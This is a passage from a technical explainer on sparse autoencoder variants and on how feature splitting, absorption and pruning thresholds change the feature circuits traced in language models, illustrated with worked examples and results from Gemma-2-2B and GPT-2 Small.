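Absorption now raises the loss. Suppose the word "short" has vector e₁ + e₂, and a small prefix contains the general latent for "starts with S" but not the latent for "short". The prefix leaves a squared error of 1 if the general latent fires at 1, and 2 if it doesn't fire. The full dictionary can reconstruct the word perfectly in both cases, so the penalty for not firing comes only from the small prefix.

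*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example from a language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents has a general latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" has its own latent and the general one no longer fires on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also has a "Lily" latent, but its general latent still fires on "Lily".

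The researchers also trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with five prefixes, the smallest containing 2,048 latents. With 40 latents active on average, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. One latent per letter was enough, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAEs. The nested SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. Feeding the reconstructions back into the language model worsened its predictions about equally for both kinds of SAE, at least when more latents were active.

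The loss protects a broad latent only from latents outside its prefix. More than half of the latents (34,816) belong to none of the smaller prefixes, so nothing in the loss stops them from absorbing one another. In shorter training runs, ten prefixes gave slightly less absorption than five, but worse predictions from the language model and latents that were harder to describe.

### Trading absorption for hedging

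Chanin and colleagues point out that a small prefix is a small dictionary, so its latents hedge by mixing in parts of features that only later latents represent. The later latents then have to undo the mixture. With the three fruits, the broad latent adds a third of every offset, so the correction for apples is

r₁ − (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/3 = (2r₁ − r₂ − r₃)/3

This correction subtracts the banana and pear offsets that the broad latent wrongly added. Any two such corrections have a cosine of −0.5, although the offsets are orthogonal.

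Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of distortion in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. They trained several types of SAE on an artificial tree of 20 features, in which three of the 11 parents had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into their children. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children separate, but its latents for siblings pointed partly away from each other.

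Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so the two can cancel. Chanin and colleagues therefore multiply each prefix's loss by a weight βₘ. They tested this on a parent feature with three child features, using a full dictionary and a prefix of one latent. With β = 0, the parent latent showed absorption. When they trained that latent only on the prefix's loss, it showed hedging. At β = 0.25, the SAE recovered the features almost perfectly.

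On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five prefixes and weighted each by the next larger prefix's weight times a constant. A constant of about 0.75 did better than 0 (an ordinary SAE) or 1 (a standard Matryoshka SAE) on probing with a few latents, on splitting, and on removing one concept without damaging others. It also kept absorption low. But results on the test of removing spurious correlations, which should measure much the same ability as the concept removal test, were better at higher constants, and they could not fully explain why. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance every family, since the best weight depends on how often the children occur.

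### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa and colleagues changed the encoder instead. Their matching-pursuit SAE starts with the whole input as a residual r. It selects the latent whose direction d has the largest inner product with r, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left:

r ← r − (d · r)d

The new residual is at right angles to the direction just used, so the next latent accounts for something the previous direction did not. Suppose, as in the corgi equation, that the dictionary has directions v and r₁ and the input is v + 0.8r₁. The encoder first selects v, which leaves 0.8r₁, and then selects r₁.

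On the artificial tree, the matching-pursuit SAE recovered the levels and the relations between siblings, as long as the siblings' directions did not overlap too much. On four vision models, it explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Costa and colleagues note that greedy selection is not guaranteed to find the best overall combination, and that the method may work poorly on flat or entangled features.

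However, the encoder does not rule out splitting or absorption. If the dictionary also has a latent along v + r₁, an input of v + r₁ has an inner product of 1.41 with that latent and only 1 with the broad latent, v. The encoder therefore selects the combined latent first, and subtracting its contribution leaves no residual for the broad latent. An ordinary SAE has to learn to switch the broad latent off for such an input, but here it stays off automatically.

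### A small dictionary for each broad latent

In a Matryoshka SAE, no parameter records which broad latent a narrow one refines. Muchane and colleagues build this relation into their hierarchical SAE. It has a top level of broad latents, and each broad latent has its own small SAE, called an expert, which runs only when the broad latent is active. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σⱼ [ zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Pⱼx) ]

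The sum covers the k active broad latents. The term zⱼdⱼ is the contribution of broad latent j. The matrix Pⱼ maps the input into a subspace of four or eight dimensions, where the expert chooses one of its 16 or 64 narrow latents, and Uⱼ maps the result back. The loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖x − x̂_broad‖² + λ₁L_ortho + λ₂L_sparse

Here x̂_broad is the reconstruction from the broad latents alone, and β is 0.1. Without this term, a broad latent could merely switch on its expert, with the expert providing the whole reconstruction. L_ortho penalizes the encoder of one broad latent for responding to the decoder direction of another, and L_sparse is a small L1 penalty.

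Muchane and colleagues trained these SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. One learned a broad latent for marriage with narrow latents for engagement, divorce and marriage itself. A hierarchical SAE with 64 narrow latents per expert reconstructed the activations about as well as a standard SAE that used four times as much computation. It also showed less absorption than standard SAEs, and its absorption increased more slowly with dictionary size.

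Part of the gain in reconstruction may come from using more latents on each input, since a hierarchical SAE with 32 broad latents active can also use up to 32 narrow ones. Muchane and colleagues also report that some broad latents remain hard to interpret and that reconstruction is still far from perfect.

### A tree in which parents control children

The Tree SAE of Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, published in May 2026, allows more than two levels. Each latent below the top layer has a parent in one of the layers above it, or an imaginary root that is always active. A child c with parent p can fire only if its parent does:

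f*_c(x) = f_c(x) if f*_p(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise

The loss requires a good reconstruction at every level:

L = Σ_l ‖x − Σ_{t ≤ l} x̂_t‖² + Σ_l α_l L_aux,l

where x̂_t is the contribution of layer t. The first sum is the Matryoshka loss with layers in place of prefixes, so the main addition is the gate between parent and child.

A child whose parent rarely fires gets little training, so Cao and colleagues periodically reassign inactive children. They define each parent's capacity C_p as the total loss on the inputs where it fires, and choose each parent's number of children k_p to make the smallest C_p/k_p as large as possible. If two parents have capacities of 12 and 5 and there are four children to assign, the first parent gets three and the second gets one.

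### False parents

Cao and colleagues also question how researchers find hierarchies in SAEs that have no explicit tree. The usual methods, including masked cosine similarity, rely on activation coverage, the share of a child's active inputs on which the parent is active too:

coverage = (inputs where both fire) / (inputs where the child fires)

One latent in a Tree SAE fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It has three children under the coverage criterion. Two of them fire on more specific time words, but the third fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The third counts as a child because coverage includes any activation above zero, and the time latent is active on those political words, though only weakly.

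Dense latents cause the same error on a larger scale. Another Tree SAE has a latent that fires on 20% of tokens and has no recognisable meaning. Its direction is close to the one along which the activations vary most. Most of the interpretable, less frequent latents have perfect coverage with it, so it would count as their parent. Coverage would be only about 20% if the latents fired independently, so the perfect scores reflect a real dependence between them, but not a shared meaning.

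A Tree SAE's gates can force perfect coverage, so these examples could be by-products of the architecture. But Cao and colleagues found a similar false pair, with a coverage of 0.98, in a Matryoshka SAE, which has no gates.

They propose a second condition, that both latents should help to reconstruct the child's concept. If d* is the direction of that concept, the reconstruction score is

S = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

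They estimate d* with a linear probe trained to distinguish tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens. The pair of political and time latents scores much lower than the other two pairs. The dense latent also has low cosine similarity with the probes for its supposed children.

A true parent can have a low score as well. Suppose the inputs are the three fruits and a zero vector for everything else. The classifier that separates apples from the rest by the widest margin points along

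0.5v + 1.5r₁ − 0.5r₂ − 0.5r₃

Its cosine is 0.87 with the apple correction but only 0.29 with the fruit direction, because being a fruit doesn't distinguish apples from pears. The score would also be 0.29 if the narrow latent had the complete apple direction v + r₁. The score can therefore show that two latents are related, but not whether the narrow one refines the broad one or could replace it.

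This is a reason to rank latents instead of setting a fixed threshold. Cao and colleagues count a pair as hierarchical if both decoder directions are among the dictionary's five closest to the probe. Coverage is still necessary. For the latent that fires on "Monday", the time latent ranks third, behind a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly", so ranking alone would choose the prefix latent as the parent.

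### Tree SAEs compared with other dictionaries

Cao and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE with 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. For each, they sampled 100 parents from the more frequently active half of the dictionary and applied the top-five test to the children they found using masked cosine similarity. For the Tree SAE, they also tested the children assigned by the tree.

| Measure | Result |
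|---|---|
| Share of pairs that pass the top-five test | Tree SAE far ahead of the other three |
| Absorption and splitting | Tree and Matryoshka similar, TopK worse, matching pursuit worst |
| Average highest cosine with another latent | Matryoshka slightly better than Tree, TopK worse, matching pursuit worst |
| Reconstruction | Matching pursuit best, then Tree, ahead of Matryoshka and TopK |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | Tree and Matryoshka similar, TopK close, matching pursuit worst |

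Pairs assigned by the tree passed the test slightly more often than pairs found by masked cosine similarity in the same SAE. The Tree SAE has a large lead on a test of the property its training was meant to produce, but on the older measures, except reconstruction, its advantage over the Matryoshka SAE is small or absent. The matching-pursuit SAE's poor absorption score fits the argument that its encoder can automatically keep a general latent from activating.

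Cao and colleagues argue that a loss at every level keeps the parent's direction close to the child's concept. They analyse one parent and one child with nearly orthogonal decoder directions. Under an ordinary loss, the child can reconstruct the concept alone while the parent is unrelated to it. A loss at every level penalises this because an unrelated parent leaves the whole concept unexplained at the first level. But this loss is lowest when the parent points exactly along the concept's direction, d*, and the child contributes nothing, which also gives a score of zero. That outcome is less likely when a parent has several children, because the parent cannot match them all, but they do not analyse that case.

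In a Tree SAE, the decoder directions of parent-child pairs with perfect coverage had an average absolute cosine of 0.044. Random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03, while a child latent that contained the whole parent direction in the fruit example would have a cosine of 0.71 with its parent. The narrow latents therefore contain very little of their parents' directions, as expected if they act as corrections. But unrelated pairs can also have perfect coverage, which would lower the average, and an ordinary TopK SAE had nearly the same value, 0.060.

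### Costs of a fixed hierarchy

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that Tree SAEs have many dead latents (latents that never fire) because the structure is rigid. In one experiment, reassigning children left almost no dead latents in any layer, while 8% of the third layer stayed dead without reassignment. That experiment applied the auxiliary loss to all layers. The SAEs in the main comparison were trained with that loss on only the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. Cao and colleagues suggest that a softer gate might help, and they note that the tree still contains pairs that fail the reconstruction condition.

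A hard gate keeps a latent from firing when any of its ancestors fails to fire, even by mistake. If each ancestor fires on 95% of the inputs where it should, and the misses are independent, a latent with three ancestors can fire on at most 86% of the inputs where it should. The hierarchical SAE has the same weakness at its single gate. A Matryoshka SAE has no gates, so a narrow latent can still fire when the broad one misses an input.

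A tree also allows each latent only one parent. Muchane and colleagues describe a broad latent for the Bay Area with a narrow one for Stanford under it. Stanford is also a university, but placing it under universities too would require a second latent. A latent for "blue square" has the same problem because it belongs under both "blue" and "square." When the Matryoshka researchers linked latents across ordinary SAEs of several sizes, they drew the result as a tree by keeping only the best match for each latent.

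The links need not mean "is a kind of" either. Divorce sits under the marriage latent but is not a kind of marriage. The marriage latent represents a topic, so its activation on a text about divorce would be a poor measure of whether anyone in the text is married.

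## What this means for circuits traced at one dictionary size

When researchers use latents to explain how a language model arrives at a particular output, they usually build a feature circuit, a graph whose nodes are latents and whose edges estimate how strongly one latent influences another. Most circuits use dictionaries of a single size. A dictionary of a different size may split features differently, which can change the circuit even though the model is the same.

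### Building a feature circuit

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) traced how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. It measured the model's output by a single number m, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The circuit's nodes were SAE latents at particular token positions, plus each SAE's reconstruction error, so that together they accounted for the whole activation vector.

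A node's importance is its indirect effect, the change in m when the node is set to a different value and the rest of the model responds. The new value can be zero or the value from a contrasting prompt ("The teachers" in place of "The teacher"). Running the model again for every latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. They estimated the effects of edges in a similar way, then dropped every node and edge whose effect was below a threshold.

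For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", a node threshold of 0.1 left a circuit of 86 nodes. Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the clause and carry the subject's number there. To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues set the nodes outside it to their average values and measured how much of the model's performance remained. They report that fewer than 100 nodes generally preserved most of it, whereas preserving half took about 1,500 neurons. The 86-node circuit, which they studied closely, preserved only 21%.

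All the dictionaries in the experiments were 64 times as wide as the model's activation vectors, so the results don't show how the circuits depend on dictionary size.

### When attributions add up

Let g be the gradient of m with respect to the activation vector x. A latent's attribution is

A = f(x)(g · d)

This estimates how much m would fall if the latent were set to zero. For the split latents, the attributions add up to

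Σᵢ Aᵢ = g · Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

If the split latents' contributions add up to the coarse contribution f₀(x)d₀, their attributions add up to the coarse attribution A₀, whatever m measures. Otherwise the difference is

A₀ − Σᵢ Aᵢ = g · Δ(x)

where Δ(x) is the coarse contribution minus the summed split contributions, as in the analysis of stitching.

This difference need not be small even when the direction, sum and projection claims are all true. All three were true of the coarse latent in the fruit example with α = 1. On an apple of strength 1, that latent contributes v + (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/3, while the apple latent contributes v + r₁. Their attributions agree only if m depends on fruit in general.

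| Gradient of the output measure | Coarse latent's attribution | Apple latent's attribution |
|---|---|---|
| v (any fruit) | 1 | 1 |
| r₁ (apples) | 0.33 | 1 |
| r₁ − r₂ (apples over bananas) | 0 | 1 |

The projection claim implies only that Δ has no component along d₀, but attribution depends on Δ's component along the gradient g. Averaging over prompts can hide the resulting difference in attribution. For example, Δ averages to zero over equal numbers of apples, bananas and pears, so if the gradient is constant, the average attributions agree even though the attributions on individual prompts don't.

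A short residual can still have a large effect. Suppose the coarse latent fires at strength 1 and has an attribution of 0.24, and Δ has a length of 0.05. The residual then has 0.25% of the squared length of the coarse contribution. But if the gradient has a component of 4 along Δ, the difference in attribution is 0.20, and the split attributions add up to 0.04.

A large reconstruction error can also have little effect on the output, so the length of a residual is a poor guide to its importance. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve GPT-2 Small's output probabilities instead of its activations. One of these SAEs raised the model's next-token loss by 0.144 with an average of 27.5 active latents, while an ordinary SAE raised it by 0.145 with 69.4. However, the SAE trained on output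 probabilities reproduced the activations in later layers much less accurately.

If a graph includes error nodes, the latents, the offset b and the error add up to the same vector x with either dictionary, so their attributions add up to the same total, g · x. If the split latents' attributions sum to 0.20 less than the coarse latent's, other nodes or the offset make up the difference. The total changes only when someone prunes the graph.

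### How pruning can delete a concept

Suppose a coarse latent has an attribution of 0.24, and a larger dictionary splits it into three latents with attributions of 0.08 each. With a threshold of 0.10, the coarse circuit includes the concept, but the finer circuit excludes all three latents. Their attributions still add up to 0.24, so the concept matters just as much to the output.

This can happen on a single prompt if all three latents are active. Split latents tend to fire one at a time, but averaging across prompts can then cause the same problem. If each of the three fires on a third of the prompts, with an attribution of 0.24 when active, each averages 0.08. Marks and colleagues average effects across examples for sentences built from a template, so a circuit could lose a concept this way. Tracing each prompt separately would keep the concept, but the node representing it would vary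 between prompts.

A lower threshold helps only if the coarse feature splits into few latents. Ten equal latents would need a threshold below 0.024, which would also admit many weak, unrelated nodes.

Splitting can also add a concept to a circuit. Suppose m is the model's preference for "are" over "is", and a latent for nouns splits into one for singular nouns and one for plural nouns. The coarse latent may have an attribution near zero because it doesn't distinguish singular from plural, while the split latents have attributions of −0.24 and 0.24. The finer circuit then includes two noun nodes that are missing from the coarser one.

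One can also keep the smallest set of nodes that covers a given share of the total, rather than use a fixed threshold. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this in *Circuit Tracing* for graphs that explain a model's output on a single prompt. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, including influence through indirect paths. They describe their thresholds as arbitrary.

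A rule that keeps the largest nodes until they cover a set share of the total attribution can still drop the concept from the finer circuit. Suppose five other nodes have attributions of 0.20 each, which brings the total to 1.24. To cover 80%, the coarse circuit keeps the coarse latent and four of the others. The finer circuit reaches 80% with the five other nodes alone, so it drops all three split latents. At 90%, it would keep two of the three.

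Keeping a larger share makes the graph harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph explains.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

How researchers combine scores across tokens also affects which latents they keep. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* scores each latent by the 99th percentile of its absolute attribution across tokens, then keeps the smallest set that covers 90% of the total score. A coarse latent that fires on 2% of tokens can have a high score. If it splits into three latents that each fire on 0.67% of tokens, all three score zero, because each is inactive on more than 99% of tokens.

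### Missing nodes, merged paths and false edges

In absorption, a general latent does not fire where a more specific one does, so the general node is missing from some graphs. A graph of how the model spells "sun" might include the latent for "starts with S", while the graph for "short" has only the "short" latent. A reader might conclude that the model spells the two words by different mechanisms, although it uses the same direction for both.

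Absorption also lowers the general latent's average attribution. If the attribution is 0.24 when the latent fires, but the latent doesn't fire on 60% of the relevant words, the average is 0.096, just below the threshold of 0.10. The absorbing latents don't make up for this because each covers few words, so its average is small too.

Even latents with clear labels often fail to fire on relevant text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes preliminary experiments in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how relevant certain concepts were to 160,000 short texts. Latents labeled brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions failed to fire on most of the highly relevant texts. The brain sciences latent didn't fire anywhere in a passage on how nerve fibres regrow. Other latents, including one that fires near the word "brain", covered some of the gaps, but the researchers couldn't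 account for every clear instance. If a circuit has no node for a concept, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

Composition, in which one latent represents two independent concepts, merges paths that may be separate in the model. Suppose a model processes "blue square" and later uses the colour for one output and the shape for another. If the concepts have separate latents, removing the source of "blue" affects only the colour output. A compound latent fires only when both concepts are present, so removing the source of "blue" switches it off, and the graph predicts that the shape output will disappear too. If the model keeps the concepts separate, the same intervention on the model will leave the shape output unchanged. This mismatch makes composition easier to detect than absorption, but only if someone runs the intervention.

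Hedging, in which a latent mixes in parts of correlated features, changes a circuit's edges. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from a source latent to a later target latent as the source's activation times a weight. For the direct path between them, the weight is the inner product of the source's decoder direction and the target's encoder direction. In the earlier example, a small dictionary's general latent had the direction 0.925v + 0.327s₁ + 0.195s₂, where v is the general concept and s₁ and s₂ are specific ones. On an input that contains only v, the edges from this latent to two later latents are as follows:

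| Source of the edge | To a latent that reads v | To a latent that reads s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| General latent, small dictionary | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Error node, small dictionary | 0.14 | −0.30 |
| General latent, large dictionary | 1 | 0 |

The edge of 0.30 to s₁ is false because s₁ is absent, and the error node cancels the edge exactly. But error nodes have no interpretation, so a reader who ignores them would see a link between the general concept and s₁.

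### Why separate and joint ablations disagree

Attribution only estimates the effect of removing a latent. Ablation measures it directly by setting the latent's activation to zero and running the model. But the effects of ablating the split latents one at a time may not sum to the effect of ablating them together, because later layers are nonlinear.

Suppose three split latents are active and each adds 0.6 to a quantity s, so s is 1.8. The table shows how much the output falls for each of three ways it could depend on s.

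| Output | Removing one latent | Sum of three separate removals | Removing all three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| The smaller of s and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(s − 1.2) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

In the second row, any two of the latents keep the output at 1, so each one appears not to matter when ablated separately. In the third row, the output requires all three, so the separate effects add up to three times the true total.

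Gradients have the same problem. In the second row, a small change in s has no effect on the output, so all three attributions are zero. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps between the two activation values, can correct this. If all three latents shrink to zero together, each gets an attribution of 1/3. Marks and colleagues used ten steps because the plain gradient underestimated the effects of nodes in the earliest layers.

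Even a joint ablation of the split latents need not match an ablation of the coarse latent. On an apple, ablating the split latents removes v + r₁, everything the model represents about the apple. Ablating the coarse latent removes v + (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/3 and leaves

(2r₁ − r₂ − r₃)/3

The model has lost the general fruit direction but keeps two thirds of what distinguishes an apple, so it might still be able to name the fruit, which it couldn't do after the joint ablation.

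### Grouping latents by hand

If a concept is spread over several latents, a researcher can group them into one node, which Ameisen and colleagues call a supernode. Their graphs use transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder predicts the output of an MLP block from its input. The MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders for circuit analysis because each SAE latent typically combines many neurons. Tracing SAE latents through an MLP block therefore gives either an enormous circuit or one that doesn't separate what happens on a single input from the model's general behaviour. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

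Transcoder latents split too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that fired on all twelve. Latents from larger transcoders tended to be less general. This test compares which latents fire at different dictionary sizes for one behaviour, but it doesn't compare the resulting graphs.

The researchers formed their supernodes by hand. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three latents respond to "digital" in different capitalizations and contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the initial D matters for this completion and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Suppressing the group weakened the later latents that promote "DA", as expected from the graph.

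Researchers who group latents in a circuit generally look for latents that promote each other and affect later nodes in the same direction. Whether a group meets the second condition depends on the output being explained. The split mathematics latents that Bricken and colleagues found all promote technical nouns, so they could form a group in an explanation of why the model expects a technical noun. But the latent for abstract algebra favours "quotient", while the one for machine learning favours "dataset". If the output is the score of "quotient" minus the score of "dataset", these two latents have opposite effects, which would partly cancel in a group.

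The first condition can lead to double counting. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph based on ordinary transcoders contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. Adding up the total influence of these latents would count much of the same signal several times. Adding up only the edges that leave the group avoids this.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that manual grouping is laborious and probably loses information. It also makes mechanisms harder to compare across prompts, because different members of a group may be active on different prompts. They usually intervene on a whole supernode at once, at whichever range of layers gives the largest effect, and check only the direction of the effects. These tests give reasonable evidence that the group matters, but weak evidence for any single edge within or between groups.

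Larger transcoders explain more of the model's computation, though with diminishing returns. But when the researchers made the same change in the model and in the simplified version behind the graph, larger transcoders gave less accurate predictions of the sizes of the effects many layers later. The predicted directions were about equally accurate across transcoder sizes, perhaps slightly worse for the largest. The researchers suspect that the errors in the predicted sizes come from treating the model's normalisation steps as fixed.

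### Grouping latents automatically

Ameisen and colleagues also tried clustering latents by their decoder vectors or their connections in the graph, but neither method produced all the groups they needed. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) instead gives a language model the descriptions of the latents and asks it to group them. On 100 questions about capitals that require an intermediate fact, this method found a group for that fact 97 times. By automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people.

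Absorption is a likely weakness of this method, because the description of an absorbing latent such as "short" rarely mentions the general concept.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups latents by how they respond to a set of related prompts, which could reveal connections that the descriptions miss. But a general latent and the latents that absorb it fire on different prompts, so the method might separate them. The paper reports medium confidence in the method for short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B and low confidence for larger models or long chains of reasoning. The accompanying post describes ablation and steering tests as planned, so there is no causal evidence yet that the groups act as units.

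In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) cluster the nodes of a graph into several levels of supernodes and report circuits for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Every dictionary was eight times as wide as its model's activation vectors, so the coarser levels come from clustering. The paper doesn't compare them with the latents of a smaller dictionary.

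There are also reasons to doubt the results themselves. The paper reports that latents for arithmetic modulo 113 have frequencies at the "divisors of 113", but 113 is prime. It also reports an exhaustive search that found a 47-node circuit in GPT-2 Small in four hours. Checking every subset of those 47 nodes alone in that time would have required testing about ten billion circuits per second. The researchers say that their validation may be circular and that they left out the attention mechanism. Until someone replicates the results, they are not good evidence that clustering recovers coarse features.

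### Is one well-chosen size enough?

Many researchers would say that one dictionary is enough if its latents are at the right level of detail for the task. Bricken and colleagues' view of a small dictionary as a summary supports this. They suggest using coarse latents to understand a category of behaviour and finer ones to study its subtleties.

The best practical evidence comes from Marks and colleagues, who edited a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses on data where gender perfectly predicted profession. A person inspected the latents in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the rate at which the classifier's output matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining after the edit raised accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as that of a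 classifier trained on balanced data. The edit needed only one dictionary size, and its success doesn't depend on whether the latents were the model's true features.

Braun and colleagues' results suggest that many fine distinctions have little effect on the output. The decoder directions of their ordinary SAE were more tightly clustered than those of the SAE trained only on outputs, with an average cosine similarity to the nearest neighbour 0.166 higher. Enlarging the ordinary SAE from 46,080 to 76,800 latents barely changed how well it preserved the model's predictions for a given number of active latents. Training on outputs might therefore be a better way to choose the level of detail than changing the dictionary size. But the latents of the SAE trained only on outputs also varied between random seeds, so another training run could produce different nodes in the circuit.

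Using a single dictionary size is easiest to justify when the result can be tested without the dictionary, such as by measuring the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. It is harder to justify when the conclusion is drawn from the graph itself, such as that the model doesn't use a concept, that two behaviours share a mechanism, or that a circuit has only a few parts. Pruning and feature splitting can change any of these conclusions even though the model stays the same.

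Ameisen and colleagues note that smaller transcoders might reduce splitting but would capture less of the model's computation. For example, a small dictionary might have a general latent for "during" but lack one for a rare concept that explains why the model outputs that word.

### Checks for a careful analyst

The simplest check is to trace the same prompts with a second dictionary size and compare attributions before pruning. For each coarse latent, an analyst can calculate A₀, the sum of the split attributions, and the difference g · Δ. The analyst should average the absolute value of the difference over prompts, since positive and negative differences can cancel, as they did for the fruits. A change in the error nodes' attribution may also show where a missing part of the concept has gone.

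Grouping latents before pruning solves the threshold problem, because three latents with attributions of 0.08 each total 0.24 and pass a threshold of 0.10 as a group. But the analyst must choose the group without looking at the attributions. Otherwise, thirty unrelated latents with attributions of 0.01 each could also pass, since they total 0.30. The analyst can again compare the group with matched random groups, and can vary the threshold to see whether the conclusion depends on it.

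An analyst can test the group as a unit by ablating each latent separately, then the whole group, then the coarse latent from the smaller dictionary. If the separate ablations have little effect but the joint one has a large effect, the latents can probably compensate for one another. If the joint and coarse ablations have different effects, the output may depend on distinctions within the concept. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes public tools for steering single nodes and supernodes, along with open cross-layer transcoders for two small models.

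When a general concept seems to be missing, the analyst can use a linear probe to look for latents that have absorbed it, as in the first-letter experiments. When a latent seems to combine two concepts, the better test is to remove the source of one and check whether the other's output remains in the model itself.

The groups should also work on new prompts. For a word such as "during", the analyst can choose the group on some prompts and test on others whether at least one member fires and whether ablating the group lowers the word's probability. Finally, the analyst should repeat the comparison with a dictionary of the same size but a different random seed. Peng and colleagues found that a new seed can change the latents almost as much as a new size. If circuits from two dictionaries of the same size differ as much as circuits from dictionaries of different sizes, splitting may not be the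 cause.
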